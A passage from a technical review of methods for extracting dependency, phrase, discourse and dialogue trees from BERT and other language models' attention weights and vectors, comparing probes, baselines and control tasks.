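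That does not require much knowledge of the whole sentence, though. The network with GloVe and distance scores 58, and it is given only two words and the distance between them. The 19-point gap between this network and the attention-and-words probe is better evidence, because it shows that BERT's attention adds something the two words and their distance don't provide, presumably information from the rest of the sentence.

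The two methods also differ in form, which makes it less certain that the 19-point difference comes from attention. The network without attention has a hidden layer and explicit distance features, while the probe only sets weights for attention heads. Clark and colleagues don't report a run with attention, GloVe and distance together, which would show more directly how much attention contributes once the classifier knows the words and their positions. Another way to test this would be to keep the probe's formula but replace BERT's attention matrices with artificial ones in which each word attends to the word at a fixed distance, such as two words to the left.

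The random-weight control doesn't fill this gap. It scores 30 points, far below the 58 of the network with distances, so the probe evidently gets little information about position from random attention. Several of trained BERT's attention heads mostly attend to the next or previous word, so some of the 47-point difference between random and trained attention must come from easier access to word position. Clark and colleagues also don't report a random-weight score for the attention-only probe.

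### Comparison with BERT's vectors

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning trained a probe on BERT's word vectors that scored 80 UUAS. Clark and colleagues compared this with their own 77 UAS and took the similar scores to suggest that the vectors contain little more syntactic information than the attention weights.

They warn that the scores aren't directly comparable. UUAS is more lenient, so the attention probe might score above 77 on it. But the attention probe uses all 12 layers of BERT, whereas the structural probe uses only one. The attention probe also gets GloVe vectors, and without them it scores only 61. Adding them is reasonable if the aim is to supply the information about word identity that BERT's vectors already contain, but then the score of 77 doesn't measure the attention weights alone.

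Classifiers trained on word vectors can also score higher than 80. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT. On the same treebank section, also with Stanford Dependencies, the probes found between 89% and 94% of governors. ELMo is unlikely to contain more syntax than BERT, so the higher scores probably come from more flexible probes with a different training goal.

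A more basic objection comes from information theory. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that two different sentences will practically never produce the same BERT vectors. In principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same is probably true of a full set of 144 attention matrices. The information may be easier to extract from one than from the other, but that depends on the classifier. The similar scores are therefore better read as a result about two particular probes than as a measure of how much syntax each part of BERT contains.

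### Detecting links and naming relations

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, split the problem into two easier questions: whether two words have a dependency link, and which of 30 relations links them. For each ordered pair of words, they collected the attention weights from all 144 heads into one vector. They trained and tested a linear classifier for each question on the Penn Treebank, with these vectors as input.

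The link classifier was right 85.8% of the time. Half its examples were linked pairs, so guessing would score 50%, but the distance between two words is also a strong clue to whether they are linked. If the unlinked pairs were random, most would be far apart. In a twenty-word sentence where 36% of links join neighbours, as in Ravishankar and colleagues' English treebank, a rule that accepts only neighbouring words would be right about 65% of the time. A rule that also accepts words slightly farther apart would probably do better. Coenen and colleagues report neither a distance baseline nor a random-weight control.

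An accuracy of 85.8% is also less impressive for parsing than it sounds. In a twenty-word sentence, each word other than the root has one governor and 18 other words it could be wrongly linked to. If the classifier made errors equally often on linked and unlinked pairs, it would wrongly accept two or three of those 18. Clark and colleagues' probe has the harder task of picking one word from the whole sentence.

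The relation classifier was right for 71.9% of linked pairs, while always guessing the most common relation would score about 12%. It recognized 97% of the objects of prepositions and 95% of determiners, but only 8% of auxiliaries and 8% of adverbial clauses. The result for auxiliaries is surprising because one of BERT's attention heads, the tenth in layer 4, finds the governor of 81.1% of them. But Clark and colleagues' results show that this head is also the best one for adjectives and for nouns that modify other nouns. In all three cases the governor is usually the next word. Attention may therefore show that "has" and "eaten" are linked without showing which relation links them.

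Coenen and colleagues conclude that the attention vectors encode syntactic information, because a simple linear model can extract it. The link classifier has only 144 weights and a constant, so it can learn little English grammar from the treebank. The conclusion is reasonable for common relations, but without a distance baseline it is unclear how much of the 85.8% accuracy reflects grammar.

### Control tasks

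Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that a model encodes syntax or only that the probe has learned to parse. To measure this, they proposed a control task with no linguistic content. For dependencies, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "cat" is assigned the last word, every "cat" in the treebank attaches to the last word of its sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's behaviour. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on real dependencies minus its accuracy on the control task.

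| Probe and vectors | Real governors | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, ELMo | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear with dropout, ELMo | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Bilinear, untrained network | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| One hidden layer, untrained network | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |

A bilinear probe scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a trained matrix. Dropout, which randomly hides parts of the input during training, made the bilinear probe more selective but helped a probe with a hidden layer much less. A probe could still find 79.9% of governors from an untrained network, which had random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, so much of the accuracy on ELMo must come from word identity and from what the probe learned on the treebank.

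The attention-only probe is much less open to this objection. It has 288 parameters and never sees the words, so it can hardly memorize a random behaviour for each word. On the control task it would probably get little more than a third of the words right, by attaching them all to the same place. Its 61 UAS would then make its selectivity well over 20 points.

The attention-and-words probe could memorize more. Its GloVe vectors identify the words, so it could learn to give a suitable attention head a high weight for each one. But it computes each weight as a linear function of the two words' vectors, which limits how many words it can treat individually. A linear rule over 300 numbers can fit random yes-or-no choices for roughly 600 words. That is a small part of an English vocabulary, but a few hundred common words make up about half of ordinary text. The probe's control score could therefore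 be substantial if BERT has attention heads that pick out the right positions.

The behaviours in Hewitt and Liang's task don't suit attention very well, because an attention-based probe can most easily exploit distance. A better control would assign each word a random distance, such as "two words to the left". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for a different kind of probe. Its probes could exploit a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control task gives all states at the same position the same random label.

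### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a probe measures how much information the vectors carry about a linguistic property, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They reject the distinction between vectors that encode syntax and a probe that learns the task. They object that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though speakers also have to memorize a great deal, such as the words of their language. They also consider the control task unlike language because each word in it always behaves the same way, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb.

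Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In 11 languages, multilingual BERT's vectors carried at most about 12% more information about the type of a dependency link, with the largest gain in English. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages. Where BERT did worse, the reason can't be that its vectors contain less information than fastText's, since one can in principle recover the word from its BERT vector. They attribute these results to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and call for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

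Small probes are useful for measuring how easily syntax can be extracted from attention weights. A probe with only 288 weights can find 61% of governors, which is more informative than a large network finding 95% would be, because the large network may learn most of the syntax itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes can show how a model organizes its information.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. It tested a method that probes a model through prompts and scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make the method the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A probe's accuracy on random labels may therefore depend partly on the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang found a related effect in ELMo, where probes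 were more selective on the second layer, probably because word identity is harder to read there. Attention weights reveal word identity even less directly, so high selectivity for the attention-only probe would be unsurprising and wouldn't by itself show that attention contains more syntax.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent controls. On this view, Clark and colleagues' random-weight attention partly serves as a control task, and its low score of 30 is reassuring. The score isn't conclusive, though, because that control gives the probe so little information about position. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, still presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe's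 accuracy.

### Nonsense words

A probe may also find governors from meaning instead of syntax. "Mouse" is a likely object of "chased" because cats chase mice, and a classifier could use that association without knowing where objects go in an English sentence. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing many of the words in a treebank with invented ones with the right endings. "The cat chased a mouse" might become "The blorp dreeved a smale". The tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do as well on the new sentences as on the originals.

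They trained two probes on the vectors that BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa produce for normal sentences, then tested them on the altered ones. With one probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, although BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline of fixed word vectors and positions. They scored the other, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, by how well its distances between words correlated with those in the tree. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only the most common links for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2's score fell slightly below that of a tree that links neighbouring words.

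Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The drop may come from a weakness in the probes, which were trained on normal sentences, where meaning is a useful clue. Invented words are also unfamiliar to the models, which have to assemble them from word pieces.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided unfamiliar words by replacing each content word with a real one that occurs in the same grammatical context elsewhere in the treebank. This gives sentences like "The window borrowed a river". In three languages, annotators judged 73% to 87% of the samples grammatical. With a probe on multilingual BERT's vectors, the UAS fell only from 74.2 to 70.4 in English and by 3.2 to 7.3 points in the other four languages. For mGPT, a multilingual decoder, it fell more, by 5.4 to 12.6 points. These results suggest that meaning accounts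 for a modest share of what such probes find. However, Arps and colleagues used a different probe, so their numbers don't directly replace the earlier ones.

Neither study tested attention weights, but the concern applies to them too. BERT computes attention from vectors that encode meaning, so "mouse" may attend to "chased" because of what the words mean. One could run either test on the attention-only probe as is. The attention-and-words probe would need real replacement words, because invented words have no GloVe vectors and the probe would fail for reasons unrelated to BERT.

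### Probes on newer models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, applied an attention-and-words probe to InternLM2-1.8B, a decoder with 384 attention heads. They trained the probe on 200 short sequences from scientific abstracts and tested it on another 100. An automatic parser provided the trees. The probe found the governor of 52% of tokens. They conclude that the model understands syntactic dependencies well, because this is far above random guessing.

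That conclusion is too strong. Random guessing would find only a few percent of governors in such sequences, but the next-word baseline usually finds about 30% in English. Ren and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a score without attention. The training set was also tiny, at most 6,200 tokens, because all the sequences were shorter than 32 tokens. If the probe followed Clark and colleagues' formula, it would have had more than 70,000 parameters even with 50-dimensional word vectors. The score of 52 could therefore underestimate what InternLM2's attention contains, and it can't be compared with BERT's 77.

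Other work on decoders, such as Aoyama and Wilcox's and *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, has mostly gone back to picking single attention heads instead of training a combination of them. The 2026 method of Liu, Ma and colleagues comes closer because it learns from labelled trees. No one appears to have trained Clark and colleagues' probes on a full treebank for a large current decoder, with distance and random-weight controls.

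A high score from such a probe might not indicate how well the model handles grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) probed the internal vectors of 32 open-weight transformers and found that the extracted syntactic features did not predict performance on targeted tests of English syntax. Aoyama and Wilcox's results for attention are more encouraging, because suppressing syntax-like attention during training made their models worse at grammar. But they measured single heads and intervened on the model, so their results don't show that a trained probe's score would predict performance.

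## Trees from the same models without attention weights

When a tree from attention weights scores little better than a chain of neighbouring words, the model may represent little syntax, or it may represent syntax that its attention weights don't show. Trees from other signals in the same model can help distinguish these two cases. These signals include the vectors that BERT computes for the words of a sentence, and how much those vectors change when a researcher masks other words.

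### Distances between word vectors

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe tests whether distances between word vectors match distances in the dependency tree. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links between them. In "The cat chased a mouse", "cat" and "mouse" are two links apart, and "The" and "a" are four links apart.

Word vectors also encode meaning, position and much else, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$ that can pick out the relevant part. If $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$, the squared distance between two words is

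$$d_B(i,j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training on a treebank adjusts $B$ so that these numbers come as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$ for every pair of words. With $n$ words in a sentence, the goal is

$$\min_B \sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(i,j) - d_B(i,j)^2 \right|$$

For a new sentence, the extracted tree is the one that links all the words with the smallest total distance.

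Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this worked better in practice. The reason may be that ordinary distances cannot match some trees exactly. If a verb has three dependents, each at a distance of 1, any two of them are two links apart. With ordinary distances, every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances avoid this problem. If each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them, by Pythagoras' theorem.

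These are some of the results on the Penn Treebank with Stanford Dependencies. The last column comes from a second probe, described below.

| Vectors | UUAS | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (chain of neighbouring words) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, before any context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
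| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

ELMo's context-free vectors contain no information about word order, so no probe could parse with them. The fact that they score below the chain is therefore weak evidence for Hewitt and Manning's conclusion that the probe can't simply learn to parse from any informative vectors. The untrained recurrent layer is a stronger control because its vectors include information about neighbouring words. It scores 11 points more than the chain, and the further 20 points that BERT-base scores are the best estimate of what BERT's training contributes.

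The probe is much larger than the attention-only probe, which has 288 parameters. For BERT-base, a full matrix $B$ has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. Hewitt and Manning found that 64 or 128 rows work as well as the full matrix, so the tree occupies a small part of the vector space. A matrix with 64 rows, the number Chen and Chin (2026) use, still has about 49,000 parameters for BERT-base.

The second probe learns a matrix that transforms each word's vector so that its squared length matches the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. The word with the shortest transformed vector is the predicted root, and the deeper word in each link is the dependent. With the vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe finds the root in 90.1% of sentences, whereas extraction from attention usually relies on the gold root instead of predicting it. Some of the information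 about the root doesn't depend on context, since ELMo's context-free vectors identify the root in 54.3% of sentences, presumably because most roots are verbs.

### Where the structural probe fails

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and two decoders, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They compared the probes' trees with trees built from distances between the raw vectors, which don't use the matrix $B$, and with trees based on word position. The probes found far more links than either baseline. A decoder's vectors therefore also contain much of the dependency tree, but the raw distances don't readily reveal it.

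The probes do worst on long links and on links deep in the tree. In sentences like "The cat quickly and silently walks", three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on the subject link by about 40 percentage points. At a depth of ten links, the probes did no better than raw distances. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Probes on BERT-large made this error less often than probes on the decoders.

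Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that neighbouring words dominate the training links, which could bias a probe towards short distances. They also say the models may encode syntax in a form that no linear map can recover, or may not fully encode it. The errors therefore don't show that a model has failed to connect "keys" with "are". *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* adds that the effect of distance depends on the relation. In BERT-base, accuracy falls with distance in similar ways for relations with similar grammatical properties.

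The predictability of the words made almost no difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that the probes should work better on nonsense than on long links. Maudslay and Cotterell measured a drop of 15.4 points for one probe on sentences with invented words, but the two results are compatible because an unexpected word in an ordinary sentence still has a familiar meaning that a probe can use.

### Perturbed Masking

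With any probe, it is unclear how much it learned from the treebank. Wu and colleagues designed Perturbed Masking to avoid this problem by requiring no additional training. Because BERT was trained to predict masked words, they measured how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of every other word.

To find the effect of "chased" on "mouse", they first mask "mouse" and give BERT "The cat chased a ___". They record the vector that BERT computes for the blank. Then they mask "chased" too, which leaves "The cat ___ a ___", and record the vector for the last blank again. The effect is the distance between the two vectors:

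$$f(x_i, x_j) = \left\lVert H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i\})_i - H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i \right\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the word to predict, $x_j$ is the word whose effect they measure, and $H(\cdot)_i$ is BERT's vector at position $i$ for the sentence without the words in braces. If a word has several pieces, they mask all its pieces together.

Repeating this for every pair of words fills a square table of effects. The table resembles an attention matrix, but it reflects everything BERT does between input and output, including the parts of the network that come after attention. It also takes more computation. A twenty-word sentence requires 210 runs of BERT (20 with one word masked and 190 with a pair masked), while a single run yields all the attention matrices.

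Wu and colleagues converted the table into dependency trees with the same two spanning-tree algorithms used on attention weights. They used the gold root for both the extracted trees and the baselines.

| Trees | UAS, English PUD | UAS, sentences of up to ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word baseline | 35.0 | 49.5 |
| Random-weight control | 10.2 | 16.9 |
| Perturbed Masking, Chu-Liu-Edmonds | 33.2 | 51.5 |
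| Perturbed Masking, Eisner | 41.7 | 58.6 |

The short sentences come from the Penn Treebank. On the parallel treebank, Perturbed Masking beats the next-word baseline only with Eisner's algorithm, which forbids crossing links. These links are rare in English, and forbidding them adds 8.5 points. Part of the lead therefore comes from knowledge about English trees that the researchers built in. They report one score per treebank for a model with random weights and don't say which algorithm produced it, so it is unclear how much the restriction would improve that model's trees.

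They also tried measuring the drop in the original word's probability. With Eisner's algorithm, this gave a UAS of only 34.1 on the parallel treebank. This is probably because BERT gives "mouse" a low probability whether or not "chased" is masked, while the vector also reflects what kind of word BERT predicts.

### Why ignoring direction widens the lead

Wu and colleagues scored their best trees in three ways. The third, Schwartz and colleagues' neutral edge direction, counts a word's predicted governor as correct if it is the word's actual governor, one of the word's dependents, or the governor of the word's actual governor.

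| English PUD | UAS | UUAS | Neutral edge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed Masking, Eisner | 41.7 | 52.1 | 69.6 |
| Next-word baseline | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Lead | 6.7 | 12.2 | 28.4 |

The lead grows because Perturbed Masking often links the right words in the wrong direction, as it does with "on" and "Sunday" in "It closed on Sunday." A reversal like this counts as two errors in UAS, one in UUAS and none in the neutral score.

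The next-word baseline has less to gain from UUAS and the neutral score. Its UUAS is higher than its UAS only where a word's governor is the word before it. The neutral score adds little more, because in English the next word is rarely the governor of a word's governor.

Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned a syntax of its own that doesn't follow any one annotation scheme. But reversed links can't account for the whole lead. UUAS, which accepts reversed links, is 10.4 points higher than UAS, and the neutral score, which also accepts words attached to their governor's governor, is another 17.5 points higher. Each reversed link can explain at most one such attachment, so for at least 7% of the words, the tree skips the correct governor without reversing a link. Few linguists would accept such a tree, in which "The" might depend directly on "chased" and not on "cat".

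*What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) compares Perturbed Masking's trees with Universal Dependencies in more detail and reports several major differences that don't correspond to anything in linguistic theory. Buder-Gröndahl questions whether human grammar is the right analogy for what BERT has learned. The extraction method could also cause these differences, since words can affect each other's prediction through meaning as well as grammar.

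Wu and colleagues argue that the trees are useful even where they differ from a linguist's. They tested this on a network that judges the opinion a review expresses about one aspect of a product, such as a restaurant's salads, and gives more weight to words close to that aspect in a tree. Here they didn't use the gold root, but chose the word that the other words affected most. On laptop reviews, accuracy was 76.0% with BERT's trees, 76.1% with trees from a trained parser and 74.4% with chains. On restaurant reviews, it was 81.2%, 81.0% and 80.8%, respectively. These differences, especially for restaurants, are too small to show much about which trees are better.

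### Phrase trees from the same effects

Wu and colleagues build phrase trees by splitting the sentence into parts whose words affect each other strongly but affect words in other parts weakly, then splitting each part the same way. On the Penn Treebank, the trees have an F1 of 42.1, compared with 39.8 for the right-branching baseline. They contain more of the treebank's noun phrases (45% against 25%) and prepositional phrases (51% against 42%), but fewer of its verb phrases (47% against 72%). Trees from attention have the same strengths and weaknesses.

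Even the small lead should be interpreted cautiously, because this parser tends to produce right-branching trees when its input is noise. Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT’s Syntactic Competence*, measured an F1 of 56.1 between the extracted trees and right-branching trees, so the extracted trees are closer to that baseline than to the treebank.

Niu and colleagues also gave the same parser other input in place of BERT's vectors. Random vectors gave an F1 of 29.7. Syntactic distances computed from the treebank trees fully determine a binary tree, yet they gave only 50.1, so the parser loses much of the structure in its input. BERT's score of 42.1 is about three fifths of the way from the random score to the score for correct distances, which is more encouraging than its lead of 2.3 points over the baseline.

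Niu and colleagues also report a result that is harder to reconcile with phrase structure. If words in the same phrase affect each other most, the effect between neighbouring words should fall as their syntactic distance rises. They expected a strong negative correlation but found a weak positive one, between about 0.2 and 0.3 on the Penn Treebank. Dependencies may be the reason. "Cat" and "chased" are subject and verb, so they probably affect each other strongly, even though the highest split in the phrase tree runs between them. Attention heads that link words to their governors cause the same problem for methods that compare neighbouring rows.

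### The layers at which parts of a tree appear

Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, used the structural probe to find where in BERT different parts of a tree form. They trained one probe for each layer on a weighted average of the vectors from all layers up to that one. They then computed UUAS separately for the links inside a phrase, such as the subject, and for the links between the main verb and its direct dependents.

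Their measure is the expected layer, the average layer at which the score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement:

$$E = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \frac{S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)}{S(L) - S(0)}$$

where $S(\ell)$ is the UUAS at layer $\ell$ of $L$. If the score for subject phrases starts at 40, rises to 70 in layer 1 and 80 in layer 2, and then stays there, the expected layer is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2)/40, or 1.25.

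On simple sentences from Wikipedia, with reference trees from an automatic parser, links inside phrases appeared in lower layers of both BERT-base and BERT-large than links to the main verb. In GPT-2, both kinds of link appeared at about the same depth.

Someya and colleagues also suggest that the main verb's links can form too early or too late for the model to get subject-verb agreement right. The evidence is thin, because BERT-base failed to prefer the grammatical sentence in only 16 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large in only 17. The failures also differed between the models, with the verb's links forming early in BERT-base and late in BERT-large.

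*Derivational Probing* doesn't score trees from attention, but its results suggest a reason why vectors give better trees than single attention heads. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so the vectors of one layer can contain links that formed at several depths. A link that forms in layer 3, for example, can still be present in layer 7. Each layer computes its attention weights anew, so an attention matrix shows only how information moves in that layer.

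### Trees from a decoder's raw vectors

Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, build maximum spanning trees from the vectors of newer decoders, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without training a probe. The similarity of two tokens is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert}$$

They allow links only from a token to an earlier one, to match the direction in which a decoder reads. No loop can arise, so finding the best tree only requires linking each token to the most similar token before it.

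The restriction also prevents many correct parses. In "The cat chased a mouse", the treebank tree links "a" only to "mouse", which comes later. StructLens has to link "a" to an earlier word, so it can find at most three of the four correct links, whatever the vectors contain.

Sakajo and colleagues measure how often a connected piece of the tree covers an unbroken stretch of text, but don't compare the trees with a treebank or with attention. For pieces of four tokens, the share is highest in the middle layers, and it falls when they shuffle the input. In training checkpoints of another decoder, OLMo 2 7B, short stretches appeared before longer ones. These results show that the vectors respond to natural word order. They don't show that the stretches are phrases, since a chain that links every token to the one before it would get a perfect score.

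Results from Diego-Simón and colleagues give another reason not to read these trees as parses. In the decoders they tested, raw distances between vectors gave much worse dependency trees than distances between the same vectors after a trained map was applied.

### How the other signals compare with attention

The table lists scores for English BERT models. Only scores with the same letter can be compared. A is UAS on the parallel treebank with the gold root, B is F1 for phrase trees on the Penn Treebank, C is UAS on the Penn Treebank and D is UUAS on the Penn Treebank.

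| Method | Use of treebank trees | Score | Trivial baseline | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No trained parameters** | | | | |
| Best single attention head | selection on the test sentences | 37.2 | 35.5 | A |
| Groups of attention heads | selection on 1,000 sentences | 52.0 | 35.5 | A |
| Perturbed Masking, Chu-Liu-Edmonds | none | 33.2 | 35.0 | A |
| Perturbed Masking, Eisner | none | 41.7 | 35.0 | A |
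| Average of three attention heads | selection on 1,700 sentences | 50.9 | 39.4 | B |
| Perturbed Masking, top-down parser | none | 42.1 | 39.8 | B |
| **Trained on treebank trees** | | | | |
| Attention-only probe | training | 61 | 26 | C |
| Attention-and-words probe | training | 77 | 26 | C |
| Structural probe, BERT-base | training | 79.8 | 48.9 | D |
| Structural probe, BERT-large | training | 82.5 | 48.9 | D |

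Among methods that need no training, Perturbed Masking is not clearly better than attention. When both methods allow crossing links, it scores four points lower than the best single attention head. It scores higher only with Eisner's algorithm, which a fair test would also run on the attention weights. The two methods have similar margins over a baseline that links neighbouring words in a chain, as measured by UUAS, which ignores the direction of links. The best attention head of multilingual BERT beats its chain baseline by 11 points, and Perturbed Masking beats its own by 12. However, the best head is chosen using annotated trees, which gives attention an advantage, while Perturbed Masking doesn't require choosing a head.

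Combining attention heads gives better trees than Perturbed Masking for both dependencies and phrases. The low scores of single heads are therefore due at least partly to examining one head at a time, and they don't show that attention is an unusually poor source of trees.

Trained probes recover far more links than untrained methods, from both attention weights and vectors. The gap between the attention-and-words probe and the structural probe is too small to rank vectors above attention, because the two probes take different inputs and are scored differently. The trained probes show that BERT's internal signals contain more dependency structure than a single attention head reveals. How much more is less certain, because part of each probe's score comes from what it learned on the treebank.

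## Discourse trees and program trees from attention

Researchers have applied the same extraction methods to discourse trees and the syntax trees of computer programs. A discourse tree shows how the clauses of a document or the utterances of a conversation relate to each other, and it leaves more room for judgment than a sentence tree. A program's syntax tree shows how the parts of the program fit together, and it follows from the rules of the programming language.

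### Trees over the clauses of a document

The smallest unit of a discourse tree is usually a clause. In "The cat was hungry, so it chased a mouse", the second clause gives the result of the first. Rhetorical Structure Theory, the most common scheme for written text, groups neighbouring clauses into nested spans until one tree covers the whole document. It also marks which part of each span matters more, and researchers use these marks to convert the nested tree into a dependency tree.

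In *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021) extracted discourse trees from models that pick out the most important clauses of a news article. These models represent each clause by one vector, so their attention matrices already hold weights between clauses. They chose the clause that received the most attention as the root, so they needed no gold root. With the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, the best attention head of one model scored a UAS of 34.5 on GUM, a treebank of mixed genres, compared with 0.9 for random matrices.

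A random baseline is too easy to beat here, because the GUM documents average 107 clauses and a random link is almost never right. On a later version of GUM, a simple chain of neighbouring clauses scores 41.7. Only 40% of the links in the attention trees join neighbours, so the trees are not just chains, but 78% of their correct links do.

A rule about sentence boundaries also helped more than attention did. When the researchers required each sentence to form its own subtree, nested trees from random matrices rose from 58.6 to 74.1 on news articles. The best attention matrix they report there scored 62.4 without the rule and 76.7 with it. (All these scores are high because the measure counts every single clause as a correct span.)

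Huber and Carenini (2022) studied BERT-base and the encoder of BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*. BERT can process only 512 word pieces at once, so they moved a window through the document one piece at a time and averaged the attention weight between each pair of pieces over all the windows that contained both. For every two clauses, they then averaged the weights between their pieces. Pieces too far apart to share a window have no measured weight, which limits what the method can find in long documents.

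The table shows results for the best attention head of each model. The score for nested trees is stricter than in the 2021 study because it gives no credit for single clauses. The score for dependency trees is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS).

| | News, nested | News, dependency | GUM, nested | GUM, dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree or chain | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
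| BERT with random weights | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| BART | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| BART fine-tuned on news summaries | 40.9 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| Parser trained on the same treebank | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

Huber and Carenini say that the trees beat simple baselines by a wide margin. For nested trees, this is mostly because the baseline is weak. It is a right-branching tree, in which every span runs to the end of the document, so it misses every paragraph except the last. The random-weight control already beats it by 16 points. BERT's lead of about 10 points over that control is good evidence that training adds something, but a baseline that used sentence and paragraph boundaries would have been a harder test.

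The dependency trees follow the same pattern as those for English sentences. BERT's trees beat the chain by 4.9 points on news and 3.5 on GUM, while BART's barely beat it. When Huber and Carenini compared the extracted trees directly with other trees, the dependency trees resembled the chain most.

Fine-tuning lowered nearly all of BERT's scores, whether the task was to judge the opinion in a review or to decide if one sentence follows from another. It raised most of BART's scores, and summarization helped more than question answering. Huber and Carenini suspect that BERT's shorter input keeps it from learning long-distance relations during fine-tuning. But the two models were fine-tuned on different tasks, which could also explain the difference. The attention heads that produced the best trees were largely the same before and after fine-tuning.

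### Trees over the utterances of a dialogue

The order of a conversation makes extraction easier, because an utterance can only reply to earlier ones. Suppose Ann asks who has wheat to trade, Bob says he has none, Cleo says she has some, and Ann offers her a sheep for it. Bob's and Cleo's answers both depend on Ann's question, and Ann's offer depends on Cleo's answer. A baseline that attaches each utterance to the previous one gets two of these three links right, but wrongly attaches Cleo's answer to Bob's.

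Chuyuan Li, Patrick Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues*, used this property on STAC, a corpus of chats among players of an online game. They averaged BART's attention weights between the tokens of each pair of utterances, or parts of utterances, and set the weight of any link to a later governor to zero. They then used Eisner's algorithm to find the highest-scoring tree without crossing links. The first utterance has no earlier one to depend on, so it becomes the root.

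Allowing links only to earlier units raises accuracy by itself. In a typical STAC dialogue of 11 units, linking each unit after the first to a random earlier one would get about 29% of the links right, compared with 10% if later units were also allowed.

BART's encoder has 192 attention heads, and the researchers tried to choose among them without annotated trees. For each head, they computed the average weight of the $n-1$ links in its extracted tree $T$:

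$$\mathrm{DAS}(T) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the averaged attention between units $i$ and $j$. The global version picks the head with the highest average over all dialogues, and the local version picks a head for each dialogue separately. The measure is higher for strong links whether or not they are correct. The selected heads were among the best 10%, but never the best one.

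They also chose heads by accuracy on 10, 30 or 50 annotated dialogues. The table gives F1 over links. On this measure, the previous-utterance baseline scores 56.8 and the best parser trained on STAC scores 73.8.

| Model | Global | Local | 50 annotated dialogues | Best head in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 56.6 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Fine-tuned to order everyday dialogues | 56.8 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
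| Fine-tuned to order STAC dialogues | 56.7 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 59.5 |

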